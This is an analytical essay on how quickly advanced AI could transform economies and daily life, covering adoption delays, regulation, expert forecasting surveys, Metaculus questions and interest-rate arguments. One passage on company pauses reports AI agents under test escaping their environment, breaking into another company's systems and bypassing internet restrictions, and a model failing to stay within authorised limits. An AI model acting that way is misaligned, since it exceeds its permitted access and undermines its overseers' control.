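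Software also has to find users. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces, most of which had gained new apps faster since mid-2025. Total downloads of new apps and time spent on them in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, as far as ratings and download counts can show. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where the benefits could be larger. Better AI could also take over the reviewing. But the study covers the field in which AI has advanced furthest, and a seventeenfold increase at the first step still led to only a 30% increase at the last.

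The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that past technologies were tools people had to learn to use, while AGI, Binder argues, would spread more like an influx of skilled workers. A firm could hire an AI system as it would an accountant, without first redesigning the accounts department, and new firms staffed entirely by AI could compete with those that adapt slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that a gradual start does not prove that AI will remain comparable to earlier inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. The adoption figures so far describe AI that needs a lot of human help, so they are weaker evidence of how fast AI that doesn't need it would spread. But even that AI would have to wait for planning permission and drug trials, as human workers do.

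### Slowing down on purpose

Some delays are deliberate. Drug regulators could approve medicines without trials, and patients would get the good ones years earlier, but they would also get many that were useless or harmful. Governments could also choose to slow change by banning robots from certain jobs, requiring a human signature on certain decisions, or refusing permits for data centres.

Governments' most practical means of control are chips and electricity, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and nobody can hide a large power station, whereas software crosses borders in seconds. Chips and electricity also limit anyone trying to speed up the build-out, since new chip factories and power plants take years. Governments can also act directly on a finished system. According to Binder, the American government temporarily placed export controls on Claude Fable 5, an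 Anthropic model, within days of its release in 2026.

Binder doubts that such limits could hold for long, because he expects that some country would allow a fully automated economy and soon become vastly richer than those that did not. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that a country which waived its permit rules could come to hold most of the world's industry. Nuclear power gives some reason to doubt this, since Italy and Germany closed their plants and Austria never opened the one it had built, even though France has generated most of its electricity from nuclear power since the 1980s. But the economic advantage of nuclear power was modest, and a country whose neighbour's output doubled every year or two would be under far more pressure. Still, a permissive country would need machine tools and chips from countries that might refuse to sell them. Restraint therefore seems unlikely to last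 forever, but it could well last more than a year.

AI companies also slowed their own work in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). In September it stopped a much wider range of work on its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

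When a company withholds a model, nobody outside the company can use it, so its new capabilities can't yet change the wider economy or daily life. The pauses were short. At today's pace, a two-week pause loses little progress, but if AI progress were ten times as fast, the same pause would lose as much as twenty weeks does now, and a rival that carried on would gain that much. Competition would then push companies to pause less often, while faster development would leave them less time to find dangerous faults before the next model arrived.

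### Where one year could be enough

Change within a single year is most plausible where a computer can carry out every step from idea to effect, and software is the clearest case. If AI reviewed and released code as well as writing it, a company could replace most of its programs in months, and people who work at a screen all day could find their jobs transformed or gone.

Cyber attack and defence could move as quickly. Chan and colleagues suggest that defenders might keep pace with attackers because both sides work mainly with code. But defenders would also have to install their fixes, often on old machines in hospitals and factories. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts within days, although Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier. What people read could also change quickly, because news, advertising, teaching material and private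 conversation already reach them through their phones. AI could come to write most of what a person reads within a year without anyone building anything.

Physical surroundings change slowly because most of what people use in a given year already exists. The United States has nearly 150 million homes and builds about 1.5 million a year, so even if every new home were completely new in kind, 99% of homes would look the same twelve months later. If robots built ten times as many, 90% would still look the same. Electricity supply also grows slowly. Binder puts its first doubling at four years, even in an all-out expansion. The effects of new medical treatments are limited by how quickly human bodies respond.

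New capabilities can cause harm faster than they bring benefits. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to make, deliver and inject each dose of vaccine. The lockdowns of 2020 show how quickly an emergency can alter daily life, even without new technology. If ordinary life became unrecognisable for most people within a year, the cause would therefore more likely be an attack, an epidemic or a sudden loss of jobs than better houses and cures.

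The change would also reach people very unequally. Developing economies use new technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones, according to *How do new technologies diffuse*. By the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid vaccines, more than half of the world's people had received a dose, but fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had. AI that needs only a phone could spread further than the vaccines did, and a farmer in Malawi might start using it for expert advice on crops and illness in the same month that an office worker in London starts using it. But at the end of the year the farmer would still have the same field, road and clinic, while the office worker might no longer have an office job.

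## What forecasters expect and how far their numbers can be trusted

Forecasters have rarely estimated the chance that daily life will become unrecognisable within a year. Most of their estimates concern economic growth, and they range from almost no change in growth to even odds of explosive growth. The estimates differ partly because forecasters answer different questions. Some assume that AI can already replace human workers, while others have to judge whether it ever will.

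### A survey of economists and AI experts

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed survey, published as *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy institutes), 401 members of the public and 38 *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests. The survey covered the American economy and took eight hours on average to complete.

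Karger and colleagues described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI is an assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can handle almost all five-day jobs, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. With rapid progress, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, AI researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory. AI counts as able to do a task only if it costs no more than a human professional and is about as reliable.

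Respondents gave each scenario a probability, then forecast growth both overall and within each scenario. These are the results for average annual growth in 2045–2049:

| Group | Average chance of rapid AI progress | Median growth forecast, overall | Median if AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
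| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists' overall forecast is almost the same as actual growth in 2021–2025, which averaged 2.4%, although they gave moderate or rapid AI progress a combined chance of 61%. The AI experts' forecast of 5.3% would mean a little more than two years' growth at that recent pace in a single year. Forecasts for 2025–2029 ranged only from 3.3% to 3.7% with rapid progress. But that period ends a year before AI has to reach the level described, so the later forecasts better show what people think such AI would do.

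Some forecasters were more optimistic than the medians suggest. If progress is rapid, a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of at least 10% in 2045–2049, and a quarter saw at least a 10% chance of growth of about 16% or more. A quarter of the economists gave a central forecast of at least 4.5%.

Economists also forecast what life would be like in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. They expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62% to 55%, and AI to assist with 62% of working hours. They put average life satisfaction at 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 6.7 in 2024. They expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth, a share last seen in 1939. These changes would be large, but most adults would still have or want a job, and the changes would take two decades.

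### Why rapid AI progress moves their forecasts so little

Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by pointing to slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars, an ageing population and falling immigration. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. Superforecasters relied most on past growth rates.

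A low growth forecast doesn't always mean that the forecaster expects a familiar world, because some low forecasts allow for catastrophe. One economist wrote that AI might advance faster than people could control it, destroy most of civilisation and so reduce growth to zero.

The respondents with the highest forecasts for 2030 expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh every obstacle. A few questioned whether American output would still be a useful measure, because much of the economy might move into space or the United States might no longer exist.

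Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little change by 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s. By then, in the rapid scenario, AI would have been able to do most work for more than fifteen years, at no more than the cost of human workers. The models of full automation predict growth of tens of percent under similar conditions. Economists who expect 3.5% growth must therefore think that some bottlenecks would last for decades, or that the models are wrong. Their forecast that 55% of adults would still have or want jobs suggests they imagine people still doing much of the work.

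The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, not about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues found the opposite. They divided the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2045–2049 into three parts:

- About 80% was each person's own uncertainty.
- About 19% was disagreement over how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI.
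- Only 0.3% was disagreement over how likely rapid progress is.

The last part is tiny because economists expect AI progress to make little difference to growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario at least a 20% chance, and another quarter gave it less than 7%. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, increasing its probability from 7% to 20% raises the overall forecast by about 0.13 points. Their central forecasts of growth in the rapid scenario differed far more, with the middle half ranging from 3.0% to 4.5%.

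However, the rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one person may imagine AI that barely qualifies while another imagines superintelligence. The calculation would then count the difference between their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics, when they actually disagree about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is small, because respondents described broadly similar kinds of AI in their written explanations. They also say their sample may not include people with the most extreme views on AI progress. The finding is therefore good evidence about how economists disagree with one another, but weaker evidence about why they disagree with someone like Aschenbrenner.

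### What the survey leaves out

The survey cannot give the probability of one extreme year. It covers two five-year periods, so a doubling of American output in 2038 would fall outside both. If output doubled in 2046 and grew by 2.5% in each of the other four years, the five-year average would be about 17%. When Karger and colleagues combined the forecasts into a single distribution for each group, they counted everything above 10% as 10%, so a five-year period that included the doubling would look the same as five years of growth at 11%. The questions were also about the United States rather than the world.

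Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 finished the survey and 121 met the conditions for inclusion. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited. Correcting for this lowered their median growth forecast for 2045–2049 with rapid AI progress from 4.0% to 3.5%, so the result depends noticeably on who took part. The survey also displayed past growth prominently, which Karger and colleagues suggest may have kept forecasts too close to it.

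### Forecasts of explosive growth and doublings

Other forecasters have considered much faster growth directly, but their numbers answer different questions:

| Event | What the forecast assumes | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output doubles within four years, before 2050 | Nothing | 43% | Metaculus, 27 October 2025 |
| A four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling | Probably that one of them happens | 57% | Metaculus, 22 April 2025 |
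| An eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling | Probably that one of them happens | 61% | Metaculus, 18 September 2025 |
| A one-year doubling comes with no earlier four-year doubling | Nothing | About 30% | Christiano |
| AI drives world growth to 20–30% a year | Nothing | About 50% by 2050, 80% by 2100 | Cotra |
| AI drives world growth to 30% a year by 2100 | Nothing | At least 10% | Davidson |
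| Explosive growth by 2100 | AI that can broadly replace human labour | About 50% | Erdil and Besiroglu |

The first row comes from WilliamKiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020), a Metaculus question that 92 people had answered. A one-year doubling would also complete a doubling within four years, unless it was a recovery from a collapse. The 43% is therefore the highest probability these forecasters could consistently give to a one-year doubling before 2050, and their actual estimate could be far lower.

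The 57% on Metaculus came from 221 forecasters, with a typical range of 40% to 65%, and had not changed by late October 2025. It is the estimated chance that events happen in a particular order, not the chance of rapid growth. The same is true of the forecast in Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), which had only 45 forecasters.

The 43% chance of world output doubling in four years is hard to reconcile with the survey. Such a doubling requires average growth of 19% a year. At least three-quarters of the economists put the chance of American growth above 6.9% in 2045–2049 at 10% or less, and at least three-quarters of the AI experts said the same of growth above 10%. World output could in theory double while American growth stayed low, or a surge could begin and end between the two periods, but neither seems likely enough to explain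 the gap. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so people who take explosive growth seriously are probably overrepresented among those who answered this one.

Christiano's 30% covers only an abrupt takeoff, meaning a one-year doubling that doesn't follow a four-year doubling, so his total probability for a one-year doubling must be higher. He chose this threshold because he thought it was more abrupt than anything in the historical record, but conceded that he had been wrong when he learned of the two early-farming cases that AI Impacts had found. He gave 10 to 20% to the more extreme events that Yudkowsky expects, and similar odds to there being no singularity at all.

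Davidson's figure is the easiest to examine because he explains how he reached it in a summary for Open Philanthropy. He gives more than a 30% chance that human-level AI arrives early enough for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100, and more than a one-in-three chance that such AI would then cause explosive growth. Multiplying the two gives at least a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100. He also gives at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy will take about 50 years to double, or grow only 1.4% a year.

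Both of Davidson's inputs are open to dispute. Cotra put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at about 80%, while Davidson, in an earlier study based on historical comparisons, put it at about 20%. If the second step has a one in three chance, the overall chances are roughly 27% and 7%. If it has even odds, the figure that Karger and colleagues attribute to Erdil and Besiroglu, Cotra's 80% gives 40%. These results are rough because the definitions differ slightly, but they show that people who accept much the same economic theory can reach estimates that differ by a factor of six.

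In the debate described earlier, Besiroglu put the probability of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10 to 20%. Both estimates also assume AI that can do most or all human work. Davidson and Houlden give probabilities that several years of AI progress will happen in one year. Their figures can't be compared with any number in the table because they are about AI capability and start from full automation of AI research.

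Company leaders have made bolder predictions, but usually with less detail. The growth predictions by Amodei and Douglas described earlier were reported without probabilities. Amodei has been more specific about jobs, and Karger and colleagues cite his suggestion in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Economists in the survey expected 6% in 2030 even with rapid AI progress, so it should be clear fairly soon which forecast was closer.

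Leaders of AI companies see new systems before anyone else, which helps them somewhat in judging what AI will be able to do. It helps them much less in judging how quickly hospitals or building firms will adopt AI. They also have a reason to predict rapid growth, because their companies raise money from investors who expect it.

### Track records

Enthusiasts have often been wrong about dates. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person could do within twenty years. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Both dates have passed, though Vinge also said he would be surprised if it happened after 2030, which is still ahead. Von Foerster and his colleagues gave 13 November 2026 as the date when the population would become infinite,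 which is impossible.

These failures show that people can believe firmly in a date on poor evidence. We can infer little from them about whether the event will eventually happen, because it could still come decades after the predicted date. Most of these people were predicting what machines could do, and said little about how much output would grow afterwards.

Cautious forecasters have made the opposite mistake, underestimating progress in AI itself. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or so, so their record is weak evidence that they can forecast AI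 in 2030, let alone growth in the late 2040s.

Opinions about AI are also changing quickly. In February 2026, researchers put a shorter version of Karger and colleagues' questions to LEAP, a panel of experts who answer surveys every month. LEAP's median economist gave rapid AI progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey. The two panels have different members, so some of the increase may not reflect a change of mind. Yet their growth forecasts were close. Assuming rapid progress, the median growth forecast for 2045–2049 was 4.0% among LEAP's economists and 6.0% among its AI experts, compared with 3.5% and 5.3% in the main survey.

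Even if economists became certain of rapid AI progress, their median growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise only from 2.5% to 3.5%. They would predict explosive growth only if they also changed their view of how such AI affects the economy. Nobody has a track record of forecasting that effect, because no economy has yet had AI of this kind.

Small samples also add noise. Between 18 September and 27 October 2025, the central Metaculus forecast for the arrival of transformative AI moved from December 2040 to May 2042, though the number of forecasters rose only from 162 to 163. This seventeen-month shift is small compared with the typical range, which runs from about 2030 to the late 2060s, but it shows that the exact date has little meaning.

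### What forecasters gain from being right

Forecasters have little to gain from accuracy on these questions. Someone who answered the main Metaculus question when it opened in 2018 may have to wait until 2050 to learn their score. Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour and offered prizes for the best written explanations, which rewarded careful argument rather than accuracy. Participants may still care about their reputations, and the survey's forecasts for 2030 can be checked within a few years.

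Scoring also gives forecasters who think abrupt change could kill everyone a reason to overstate the chance of gradual change, since nobody would be left to collect a score. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a four-year doubling comes first and a 40% chance that an abrupt takeoff comes first, and thinks half of the abrupt takeoffs would kill everyone. Those deadly cases make up 20% of the total, so the four-year doubling comes first in 60 of every 80 cases that anyone could score. A forecaster who cared only about the score would therefore report 75% instead of 60%. There is no way to tell how many Metaculus users think like this, and many probably just report what they believe.

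### The argument from interest rates

Financial markets might avoid some of these problems, because investors risk their own money. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* that real interest rates (rates adjusted for inflation) show what investors expect from AI. EMH stands for the *efficient market hypothesis*, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.

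People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, because an extra dollar will matter less to them when they are rich. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save either. Borrowers therefore have to offer higher rates in both cases. In a standard simplified model,

*i* ≈ *d* + *x* + *θg*,

where *i* is the real interest rate, *d* is how much people discount the future out of impatience, *x* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is growth in consumption per person, and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Explosive growth raises *g* and deadly AI raises *x*, so both push rates up.

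*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) makes a similar argument in an appendix and adds that interest rates would rise as companies borrowed to build chip factories and power plants. It also predicts that companies AI could replace would lose value, while AI companies and their suppliers would gain.

In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, Chow and colleagues prefer real interest rates to share prices as a guide. Rates affect the price of every asset, because a price reflects future income discounted to the present. AI could raise an AI company's future profits but also raise interest rates, which would make distant profits worth less today, so the company's share price could move either way.

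In early 2023, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year horizons were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. They did not claim that the rates alone showed which was true.

Low rates are better evidence against near-certainty than against a modest chance. To illustrate, consider a bond that makes a single inflation-adjusted payment after 30 years. Suppose that consumption normally grows by 2% a year, people discount the future by 1% a year, and *θ* is 1. After 20 years, AI might either raise growth to 30% for the last ten years or kill everyone. The yearly interest on the bond would then be:

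| Chance that AI has this effect | If it causes explosive growth | If it causes extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 11.7% | Nobody would buy the bond |

A 10% chance of transformation adds only a few tenths of a percentage point to interest rates, which changes in government borrowing or saving could easily hide. Low rates would therefore be hard to explain if investors saw a 50% chance of transformation within 20 years, but they are compatible with a probability like Davidson's 10%. Interest rates also don't indicate how sudden the change would be. Ten years of growth at 30% and a few consecutive one-year doublings could make people equally rich by the time a bond pays out, and the bond's price today would then be the same in both cases.

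The main objection is that investors can't profit from being right. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that betting on AGI arriving early ties up money until the investor is either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. An investor who expected this early arrival would spend more now instead, but no individual can spend enough to move the market. A comment on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* adds that no financial analyst is paid to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

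The objection is strong if other investors learn the truth only when the transformation begins, but a bet could pay off in time if they changed their minds earlier. In the example above, a rise in the perceived chance of explosive growth from zero to 50% would cut the bond's price from about 41 cents per dollar of final payment to about 22 cents. Someone who had bet against the bond could then buy it back for little more than half the earlier price, possibly many years before AI changed anything. But they would have to survive any losses while they waited, and other investors would have to adopt their view before the money stopped being useful.

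Interest rates in early 2023 are some evidence that investors did not confidently expect a transformation within a few decades. A later rise would not prove that they had changed their minds, since heavy borrowing for data centres could push rates up even if lenders expected only ordinary profits.
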